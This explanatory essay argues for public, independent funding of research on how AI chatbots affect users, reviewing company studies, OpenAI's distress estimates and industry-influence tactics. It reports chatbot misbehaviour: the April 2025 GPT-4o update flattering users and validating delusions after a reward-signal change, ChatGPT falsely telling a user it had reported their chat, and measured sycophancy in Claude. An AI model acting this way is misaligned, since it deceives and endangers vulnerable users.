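# Public funding for research on how AI systems affect their users, and its independence from the companies that build them

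## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Companies that build AI chatbots also study how the chatbots affect the people who use them. They have the conversation records, and they can change the product and observe the effects. Since the early 2020s, a number of academics and campaigners have argued that this work is valuable but not enough on its own, and that governments should fund research outside the companies and make the results public. They draw on older disputes about tobacco, medicines and social media, where companies also held much of the evidence about their own products. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short studies or company disclosures, and lists public funding for longer studies among the options Congress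 might consider.

Suppose somebody wants to know whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could search its records for people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day. It would see how long they stay and what they write, but it would have to ask them whether they had supper with a friend. Outsiders would also have to wonder whether OpenAI would have published an unfavorable result.

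A polling firm can ask people directly. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey in which young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This doesn't establish whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier work in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use could then isolate them further from the people around them. Surveying the same people again later helps somewhat. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) drew on 439 people who answered a follow-up survey, and linked sustained companion use to lower wellbeing through less human contact. But these people had chosen how much to use a chatbot, and whatever led to that choice may also explain the result.

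A university team can decide how long people go without AI instead of leaving the choice to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension to block the sites. Loneliness fell in the two-week group, relative to the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). This effect was small, but it was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. Surprisingly, people who used AI for more time each day did not benefit more than lighter users, although people who had held an account for longer did benefit more. The trial is therefore decent evidence that ordinary use can make people a little lonelier, but it provides no evidence that heavier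 use increases the effect.

Even this trial had gaps that OpenAI could have filled. The researchers relied on participants' own estimates of their daily use, and they had records of what people did after the trial only from the 326 who agreed to share them. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study lasted only five weeks, including follow-up. A public agency could pay for a study lasting years, but its researchers would still need either OpenAI's records or many volunteers willing to take part for that long.

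### Effects that nobody aimed at

This kind of loneliness is an *unintended effect on users*, meaning a change in their wellbeing, beliefs, relationships or skills that the developer did not aim for. Such effects can be good. For example, some experiments have found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness. People mostly worry about other kinds of unintended effects.

Emotional dependence is the best known of these effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as intense need and craving, unhealthy submissiveness, and patterns of thought such as self-deception. It also cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of possibly heightened attachment to it, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reported research in which some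 users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality.

Flattery is another. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five therapist characters on the chatbot platform Character.AI. A tester watched the characters answer a user with mental health concerns and complained of "excessive flattery". This behavior can develop without any engineer intending it, because developers commonly tune a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. A chatbot that agrees with someone who has a delusion can make matters worse.

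Another effect is loss of skill when people hand over tasks they used to do themselves. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used an online questionnaire to ask young adults about their dependence on chatbots, and traced it to chronic use, the wish for efficiency and the habit of delegating. These self-reports don't establish that anyone writes or reasons worse than before.

Deliberate misuse is a separate subject. A person who gets a chatbot to write malware intends the harm, and the victim is usually somebody else. A tester can check for that danger in an afternoon by asking the model for malware. Testing whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier takes human subjects and more time, which is a large part of why it matters so much who pays for the research.

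The word "unintended" is hard to apply to companion apps. Their makers design them to foster a lasting personal relationship, so they intend users to become attached, and dependence may only be more attachment than anyone wanted. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesises that some harms come from the goals developers optimise for. A company that rewards long conversations may make users dependent without intending to, and an outsider will have trouble distinguishing it from a company that knew this was happening and carried on.

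### Who pays and who does the work

*In-house research* means studies that a company's own staff do on its products and users. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) is mainly in-house, although OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on the accompanying randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). *Company-funded research* means work that outsiders do with money from a company whose products they are studying.

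*Philanthropic research* is funded by foundations and charities. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, supports a new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition together with the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Donors also have views, and a Fairplay attorney has already said that AI chatbots and toys have caused serious harm to children. A sceptic could therefore ask the coalition the question campaigners put to OpenAI, which is whether it would have published the opposite result.

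*Publicly funded research* uses money from taxes or levies, and a public body decides who gets it. A *levy* is a compulsory charge on an industry, spent by a body the industry does not control. In the United States, the public body would usually be the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health.

Studies often combine public and company funding. The National Science Foundation, a Stanford institute and OpenAI all funded the trial by Zhao and colleagues, with OpenAI's grant going towards paying the participants. The researchers state that they had decided to study ChatGPT before OpenAI gave them anything, and that OpenAI had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

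### Two meanings of "public domain"

People who call for this research to be "in the public domain" may mean that the money should come from the public purse. They may also mean that the results should be open to all. *Open results* are findings, methods and, where privacy allows, data that anyone may read and use. (Lawyers have a narrower use of the phrase, for works without copyright.)

Publicly funded research can also be publicly available, but it is not always. The Congressional Research Service is publicly funded, and its reports carry no copyright in the United States, except for material borrowed from others. Yet Congress did not publish these reports for the general public until 2018. Access to a study of chatbots or social media can also be limited, even when everyone involved means well. If a government grant pays for work on data that a company supplied on condition that the researchers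 not share it, other scientists can read the conclusions but cannot check them.

Research can also be open without public money. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) makes the company's own report and the joint trial with MIT free to read online. Zhao and colleagues, who had mixed funding, posted their code and data. A law or a grant condition could require privately funded researchers to make their work open, so the case for public money needs a reason beyond openness.

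### The five premises

Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues (2022) made an early and fairly full statement of that case in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The seven writers, members of the newly formed Coalition for Independent Technology Research, wrote to the White House science office about its plan for federal AI research. They argued that a handful of companies control both the systems that shape public life and access to what anyone would need to study them. They compared leaving the research to those companies to trusting carmakers alone to test the safety of their own cars. Research from companies "should not be dismissed", they wrote, but should be part of a system of oversight that includes outsiders. They asked for more funding for researchers independent of the industry, for secure shared datasets, and for journalists and civil society groups to be included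 alongside academics.

The comparison with cars is good but needs some care. American carmakers certify their own cars, which is tolerable because a federal agency and an institute funded by insurers also buy some of the same models and test them. That fits the Coalition's wording, which objects to companies being the *only* testers. The comparison fits chatbots less well. Anyone can buy a chatbot subscription and see what the model answers, just as anyone can buy a car and crash it, but the harm in question happens to other people over months, in conversations the tester never sees. The seven authors were also thinking mainly of other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and moderate posts, so part of their evidence applies to chatbots only by extension.

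Others have made parts of the same case. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, measured the movement of AI researchers from universities into companies. They warned that company laboratories may discourage staff from research that doesn't suit the business, and wanted more research capacity in universities and government. Put together, the argument has five premises:

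1. Companies can see effects on their users that nobody else can see.
2. Companies' incentives affect what they study and what they publish.
3. Company grants to outside researchers do not remove that influence.
4. Without public money, too little of this research gets done.
5. Publicly funded researchers can be independent enough for people to believe them.

The conclusion is that publicly funded research with open results should complement in-house research, not replace it. All five premises are needed, because each rules out a simpler arrangement. If commercial incentives did no damage to in-house research, governments could rely on the companies' reports. If company grants fixed the damage, or if charities paid for enough research, public funding would be unnecessary. If nobody believed the publicly funded results, they would only add to the disputed findings. And if companies had no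 special view of their users, it would be hard to justify giving their own studies much weight.

The companies' special view of their users is most valuable when an effect is rare. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a trial with 625 people would include about one person with signs of heightened attachment, perhaps a few more since it recruited daily users. OpenAI can find thousands of such people. The advantage is smaller for effects that happen away from the screen, because researchers can ask people about them. Zhao and colleagues learned this way that people saw more of each other during the two weeks. So the claim that "nobody else can see" is true for some effects and exaggerated for others.

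The premise about incentives does not imply that anyone is lying. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give the longest academic version of the argument in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, and they stress that the methods they describe typically involve no fraud. One is *selective publication*, releasing some completed studies and withholding others depending on their results. Another is *design bias*, choosing samples, durations, measures or thresholds that make a wanted result more likely. For example, a company could run three sound trials on loneliness and release only the one that found no harm, or it could spend a week measuring an effect that takes a year to develop. A motive to do this is not evidence that companies do it. They also have a motive to find problems early, since doing so may help them avoid a scandal or regulatory action later.

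OpenAI helped pay for the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and the results were unfavorable to the company's product. This refutes the idea that funders always get the answer they want. A subtler worry is *industrial selection*, in which companies shift a field's findings by funding researchers whose methods already suit the funder, without changing anyone's views. One unfavorable study can't settle whether this happens, because the effect would only show across many grants, including the applications a company turned down. Critics also use the term *grantwashing* for when a company gains credibility from small research grants while withholding the data needed for an answer.

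The argument that there is too little research starts from a familiar point in economics, that a firm which pays for generally useful knowledge captures only part of the benefit. Findings about how AI systems affect their users may also reduce the firm's sales. Benesch and colleagues quoted the government's own case for spending where "industry has few incentives to invest". *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) adds a comparison with medicines, where private investment can neglect the needs of poorer people. An article from the University of Southern Queensland (2025) complained that nobody was monitoring harms to chatbot users systematically and impartially. However, a fair number of studies have appeared in 2026, several of them cited above. They are mostly short, and the Congressional Research Service suggests studies of more than a year. Saying that the studies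 are too short is more useful than saying there is too little research, because readers can check how long a study lasted.

The last premise gets the least support in the 2022 comment. Benesch and colleagues cited polling in which Americans put little trust in the leaders of technology companies, but people who distrust a company may not trust a professor with a government grant either. Governments have interests too, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025) says that neither political interests nor corporate agendas should dictate what the public learns about technology. Independence also depends on more than money, because a researcher on a public salary may still rely on *access by permission*, meaning access to data or models that a company grants on its own terms and can withdraw. The alternative is *mandated access*,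 where a law requires the company to open its data to approved researchers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues are suspicious of the industry, but they say they do not want "an absolute firewall" between companies and universities, because collaboration can give academics data they would not otherwise get. In the loneliness case, OpenAI might identify unusual patterns of use among all its users, while a publicly funded team might follow a few thousand people for three years. If their findings differed, open methods would at least let a third party find out why.

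## What companies can learn from their own users

OpenAI records what people type to ChatGPT and what it answers. The company can link each conversation to an account and follow that account for months. According to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), AI companies also log events such as safety filter activations, and they share very little of this data with anyone.

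Outsiders occasionally get hold of one user's history. Fortune (2025) described how Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full chats of a man named Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. Adler found that the chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had reported their conversation to OpenAI. He made this useful discovery from a single transcript, but he couldn't tell from it how many other people had been through something similar. OpenAI could at least try to count them.

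A company can't read every conversation its users have with its chatbot, so it uses *classifiers*, programs that sort conversations under labels. A classifier is often a language model prompted with a question about the conversation. OpenAI, for example, uses one to check whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name such as "honey", with yes, no and unsure as the possible answers.

A developer can also run an *A/B test*, in which it gives a new version of the model to some users, chosen at random, and leaves the rest with the old one. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause. A university can't run such a test on a hundred thousand ChatGPT users, because it can't change the model they use.

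### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until late 2024, according to a New York Times investigation that also appears as MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the MIT Media Lab on two studies, which they published in March 2025. One used OpenAI's records and a survey, and the other was a randomised trial.

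For the first, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports, the researchers ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Five broad ones looked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. Twenty narrower ones looked for particular behavior, such as a user expressing affection. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations and the researchers kept only the labels. (OpenAI does let people read some chats for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that humans were reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve the models.)

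The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They defined heavy users as people who were among the thousand senders of the most voice messages on at least one day of the study, and compared them with a random sample of voice users. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

Signs of emotion were unevenly distributed among the heavy users themselves. Among the roughly 6,000 mostly English-speaking users studied, the majority almost never triggered the classifier on most measures. The rate rose steeply in the top tenth, and a few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

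OpenAI followed these heavy users for up to three months. Most of them changed little. The number of emotional conversations rose for a few users and fell for a few others, but the researchers could not say why because they knew too little about them. A user whose messages become more desperate may be reacting to the chatbot or to something else in their life, such as a divorce.

The survey was an eleven-question pop-up that 4,076 people answered in November 2024. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. The researchers still used the answers to check the classifiers. Among the roughly 400 respondents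 who spoke mostly English, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, offered them $100 for finishing, and asked them to use a specially prepared ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot (text only, a reserved and professional voice, or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of task. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as saving money, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. By the end, the nine groups had an average of 109 people each.

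The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness and contact with other people at the start of the trial. They did not measure emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use (use that looks compulsive or unhealthy) until the end of week one, so the trial would have missed anyone who became attached within days.

The accounts of what the trial found don't quite agree. According to OpenAI's summary, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the analysis behind that summary, but a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

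The revised conclusion is safer because adjusting for time spent is risky. The researchers assigned the versions, but participants decided how long to use them, and the version may have influenced that decision. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Suppose an engaging voice leads mildly lonely people to talk for hours, while only very lonely people spend hours typing. Among people who spent the same number of hours, voice users would then be less lonely than text users, even if the voice did nothing to reduce their loneliness.

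Newspapers mostly reported a correlation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less, and the heaviest users had become more dependent on it. As in the surveys of companion users, the loneliness may have come first, since participants who were lonelier at the start also had more emotional conversations. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, heavier users gained nothing extra from giving up AI, which is another reason not to assume that heavier use caused these outcomes.

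On average, the participants ended the month slightly less lonely and also less sociable. Every group had a chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused these changes. ChatGPT may have comforted people while taking up time they would have spent with friends, or the time of year may explain the results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot and found no significant overall effect on people's social lives after 21 days. With 183 participants, however, it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Dropout is also a problem for the OpenAI and MIT trial, which only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed. If people who disliked what the chatbot was doing to them were more likely to leave, the results would make it look more harmless than it is.

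Even with these faults, the trial showed that OpenAI could have wrongly concluded from its records alone that voice makes conversations more emotional. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers for emotional content flagged voice three to ten times as often as text. In the trial, where people could not choose their version, the classifiers flagged the chatbot's own messages more often in text than in either voice. The trial's voices had special personalities, so the two comparisons don't match exactly, but the most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud.

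OpenAI's researchers wrote that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly when the researchers are looking for harm. They therefore recruited and paid volunteers, as a university would, although OpenAI could have run the experiment on its ordinary users without telling them. OpenAI's special contribution was to set up the accounts and record how people used them.

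### From a percentage to a number of people

In the first months of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for users in distress, according to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation. That October, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of distress in a given week. Particle News' *OpenAI says over 1 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT* gives the figures as 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

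ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first percentage comes to 1.2 million people and the second to 560,000. These figures can't be added together because some people will be in more than one group.

These numbers are very sensitive to mistakes by the classifier, because nearly everyone it examines is fine. Call the share of users it flags *r*, the share who really have the signs *p*, the proportion of those people it catches *s*, and the proportion of everyone else it flags by mistake *f*. Then

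r = p × s + (1 − p) × f, which rearranges to p = (r − f) / (s − f).

The table applies this to the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning. The error rates are invented, to show how much the results depend on them.

| Other users flagged by mistake | True number if the classifier catches 90% | True number if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,330,000 | 2,400,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 890,000 | 1,600,000 |
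| 10 in 10,000 | 440,000 | 800,000 |
| 14 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 160,000 |

If a classifier catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000 people who are fine, two-thirds of the people it flags are fine, even though that error rate would be superb for a medical test. At 15 in 10,000, the false positives alone would account for the whole 1.2 million. Heavy users make this worse, because someone who has fifty conversations a week can be wrongly flagged in any of them.

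OpenAI's estimate could be several times too high, or about half the real number. The company acknowledged limits to its measurements, according to Particle News. Changes in the estimate over time are more reliable than the estimate itself. If the classifier makes the same mistakes every week and the flagged share doubles after an update, something has probably changed. But a new model with a warmer style might trigger the classifier even if the users haven't changed.

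The figures also don't establish that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even if they had never used it. The estimates are better evidence of need. Even by the lowest estimate in the table, tens of thousands of people discuss suicide with a chatbot each week, so its answers matter.

OpenAI also tried to measure the answers. More than 170 psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 of them and found that the latest version of its GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. The model behaved as intended on OpenAI's suicide tests about 91% of the time, up from 77%, although its safeguards could still weaken in long conversations. This is decent evidence that the answers improved, but the reviewers graded text, and nobody followed up with the people who had received it.

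### Who reads the flagged conversations

A count is a start, but somebody has to read the conversations to understand them. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, describes a "tiny group" whose job is to go through millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The group cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

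They fall behind because the classifiers flag too many people. If 1.2 million people a week are flagged for suicidal planning and a reader spends five minutes on each, the work takes 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. Reviewing flags for psychosis and emotional reliance would take more. OpenAI could read a random sample carefully enough to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, but this would not help most of the people flagged.

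OpenAI has been using AI for more of the reading. Its alignment blog describes AI judges that go through millions of conversations in several languages, pick out places where the model behaved badly, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the problems. These descriptions are an advance on yes-or-no labels and could reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. But the judges' account of the effect is still a guess based on the text, as Sarah's was.

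Identifying a user in trouble doesn't guarantee that they get help. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported failures in the alerts that ChatGPT is meant to send to the parents of teenagers at risk. Chakarian also covered OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use the product, released in October 2026.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft have looked for

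Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published several studies of its own users' conversations. In June 2025 it reported that about 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional ones, in which people wanted things like advice, coaching or company. Companionship and romantic role-play together made up less than half a percent. Users' messages tended to become slightly more positive during these emotional conversations. That is mildly reassuring, but someone can cheer up during a conversation and still be worse off after a year of them. The small percentages may also reflect who uses Claude, which many people pay for to help with their work, so they can't be applied to companion apps.

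In a January 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers and academic colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations for signs of *disempowerment*, meaning that a chatbot might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or do things they would not otherwise have chosen. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, involving false beliefs, occurred in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than others. If that is right, a company that relies on its users' ratings will have trouble detecting this kind of harm, and may even train its model to cause more of it.

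*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a study Anthropic published in 2026, also reported flattery. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, but less often on other topics. Outsiders would find this hard to discover. They could ask Claude made-up questions about a marriage, but they would not know which questions users really ask or how users push back when they don't like the answer.

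Microsoft has instead followed people over time. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* covered 149 people for five weeks. It encouraged 89 of them to use an AI tool for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. Perceived attachment to AI rose. The tools included Google's and OpenAI's as well as Microsoft's, so Microsoft evidently did not need its rivals' records to study their products. It recruited people and asked them questions, which a university can do just as well.

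### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented example of a company having a great deal of information about its users and still reaching the wrong conclusion. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the episode.

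The problem began in training, where OpenAI rewards the model's answers using several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used its memory of each user and more recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

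The company then ran its usual checks on the new version. The model generally did well on the automated tests, which use prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style.

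No test in the release process measured flattery. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, and had published the studies with MIT only a month earlier, but it did not use that work to decide whether to release a model. The managers went ahead because the numbers were favorable, although a few colleagues were uneasy.

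OpenAI said that users "liked" the model. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, adds that the new version won the A/B test because people came back to ChatGPT more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned against releasing it. Return visits are a particularly bad measure here because they count as a success whether a person comes back because the chatbot is useful or because they can't stop. Testing ten times as many users would have made the result more precise, but it would have been just as misleading.

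OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back a model for problems with its personality, even when A/B test results look good.

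OpenAI spotted the problem within days, but so did its users, who complained in public. Flattery is easy for users to notice, so this case is weak evidence that companies see what others can't. Outsiders learned why it happened, which tests had missed it and what the testers had said only because OpenAI decided to tell them.

### Where the records stop

In-house research works best for counting rare kinds of conversation, measuring exactly how much people use a chatbot, and comparing versions of a model. It is much weaker for studying what happens to people afterwards.

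An Observer investigation describes a British man called Jim who suspected that a chatbot was making him ill but couldn't get his family or doctors to understand him. Desperate for a medical assessment, he damaged his neighbour's property, called the police and begged them to take him to jail. In April 2025 he was sent to a psychiatric hospital under the Mental Health Act. His doctors now believe that prolonged chatbot use brought on a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to make the connection.

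The chatbot's developer might have had weeks of strange messages from Jim before they stopped. In its records, he would look much like a user who got bored or switched to a rival product. The hospital's files had his diagnosis but nothing about the messages. A classifier can flag signs of possible psychosis, but to find out how many of the flagged users become ill, somebody has to link the two sets of records or follow up with the users in person. A company could do this with its users' consent, but health services and universities are better placed to because they already have clinicians who can make the diagnosis and ethics committees used to such requests.

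The company's records also leave out people who are affected by a chatbot but never open it, such as Jim's neighbour, the husband whose wife now confides in ChatGPT instead of him, and the schoolchild whose friends would rather talk to a companion app. An A/B test can't measure these effects because it only compares users with other users. Researchers would have to study whole families or schools, including the people who don't use AI.

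Even where the records are good, other scientists can't easily check the conclusions a company draws from them. OpenAI published the questions its classifiers use, so anyone with a collection of conversations can apply the same questions to it. However, outsiders don't have the 3 million conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, so they can't check a sample of the flagged conversations to see whether the flags were right. The trial is easier to repeat, because it used standard questionnaires and the researchers had registered their main questions in advance. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a team that repeated the trial exactly would probably be testing a different chatbot.

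## How commercial incentives can shape what is studied and published

A company that can follow its users for months also decides which questions to ask about them, which studies to finish and which results to release. These decisions can mislead the public even if every number the company publishes is correct.

Suppose OpenAI's managers worry that a warmer voice makes people dependent on ChatGPT. Besides selective publication and design bias, they could decide not to investigate, keep the findings to themselves, or study the personalities of the people who become dependent instead of the effects of the voice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe all five methods, with examples from tobacco, asbestos, oil and social media.

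### How to mislead without lying

The easiest way for a company to avoid unwelcome findings is to leave the question unstudied. This is also the hardest to detect, because there is no study to leak. It can happen without a bad motive. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for flattery, apparently through oversight. Outsiders could not have distinguished this from a deliberate choice to avoid the answer. Publicly funded researchers are most useful in such cases because they can study the question themselves.

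Companies can withhold research findings they dislike. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged people's lungs, because their own employees fell ill. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists made very accurate forecasts of carbon emissions and had compelling evidence of climate change. Both industries kept quiet. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that neither had a remedy that would have preserved its profits. If the lack of such a remedy is what tempts companies to withhold findings, AI companies would probably be fairly open about faults they can train out of a model, such as flattery. They would probably be more guarded about harm from features their customers pay for, such as a companion app's displays of affection.

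Technology companies are more likely than most to discover by accident that their products are harming people, because the products record how people use them. Their scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so these discoveries can easily stay inside the company.

Selective publication is subtler, because what the company publishes may be true. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued in research it released that Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves their wellbeing, gets them to vote and lengthens their lives. Facebook employees also published a study in which hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms at about that time, so it might have fallen on Facebook without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research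 on a measure that failed. They suspect that the bans were not the first measure the company tried, and they complain that they can't check.

Design bias can affect even a study that a company reports in full. Researchers at Twitter (now X) tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. They found a meaningful reduction, but they measured sharing only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The notes would have looked much less effective if they had counted all of it.

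A company can also adjust how much evidence it requires. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, whereas Meta and academics corrected their results more strictly in their joint study of the 2020 US election. The contrast is suspicious but weak evidence of bias, because researchers who test many outcomes at once should be stricter.

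The length of a study matters most for unintended effects on users. Nearly everybody already uses social media, so experimenters usually ask people to stop for a while. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to testing the language-learning app Duolingo by asking long-time users to give it up for a week. They would still speak the language, so the experimenter would conclude that the app had taught them almost nothing. A short break can even make an effect appear reversed. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and may gain weight, so a two-week trial could make cigarettes look healthy.

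Researchers with no commercial incentive also run short trials, because long ones are expensive. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI for two weeks, may have understated the harm because it was short. A company that wants a reassuring result can therefore choose a common method that is unlikely to find much harm.

The last method is to shift attention from the product to its users. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but research on it can distract people from sugar's role. Facebook argued in a study that its users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarization. More recently, industry researchers have partly blamed the harm from social media on people's negative beliefs about it.

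The equivalent for chatbots would be many studies of what kind of person becomes dependent on them. Some of that research is useful, since lonely people do seek out companion chatbots. But it can't establish what a developer should change. To find that out, researchers have to vary something the developer controls, as OpenAI and MIT did with ChatGPT's voice.

### Twenty honest studies

Selective publication can do more damage than most people would guess. Suppose that using a chatbot increases loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, about as much as giving up AI reduced it in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and that a company runs 20 honest studies of this effect. Each study has a standard error of 0.10, so chance typically moves its result by about that much in either direction. A trial that splits 400 people into two equal groups is roughly this precise.

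The managers release only the studies that put the harm at 0.05 or less. For a study to come out that low, chance has to move it at least half a standard error below the truth. This happens about 31% of the time, so around six of the 20 studies appear. Their average is

0.10 − 0.10 × φ(0.5) / Φ(−0.5) = 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.352 / 0.309 ≈ −0.01,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

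Anyone who combined the six studies would think that the chatbot made people very slightly *less* lonely. The usual 95% margin of error for six such studies is about 0.08 either way, so they would also wrongly rule out the true harm of 0.10.

Now suppose that publicly funded teams run studies of the same quality and publish all of them.

| Public studies added to the company's six | Average harm in everything published |
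|---|---|
| None | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

Twenty public studies are enough to show that the chatbot does harm, but the average is still more than a quarter too low. Even with a hundred, it is slightly too low. A reader could get the right answer by averaging only the public studies, but would then lose all the in-house research, including the only good evidence on rare effects.

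A register of studies would do better. If the company had to list each study before starting it, readers would see that 14 of the 20 were unreported. If it also had to report every result, the average would return to 0.10 without any new studies.

Medicine has registers of this kind, which governments and journals strengthened after misleading reports of drug trials. Journals that publish research on technology don't usually require registration, even for experiments on health and wellbeing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals should require approval from an independent ethics board for all research on people, and perhaps registration too. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the research companies attempt goes unpublished.

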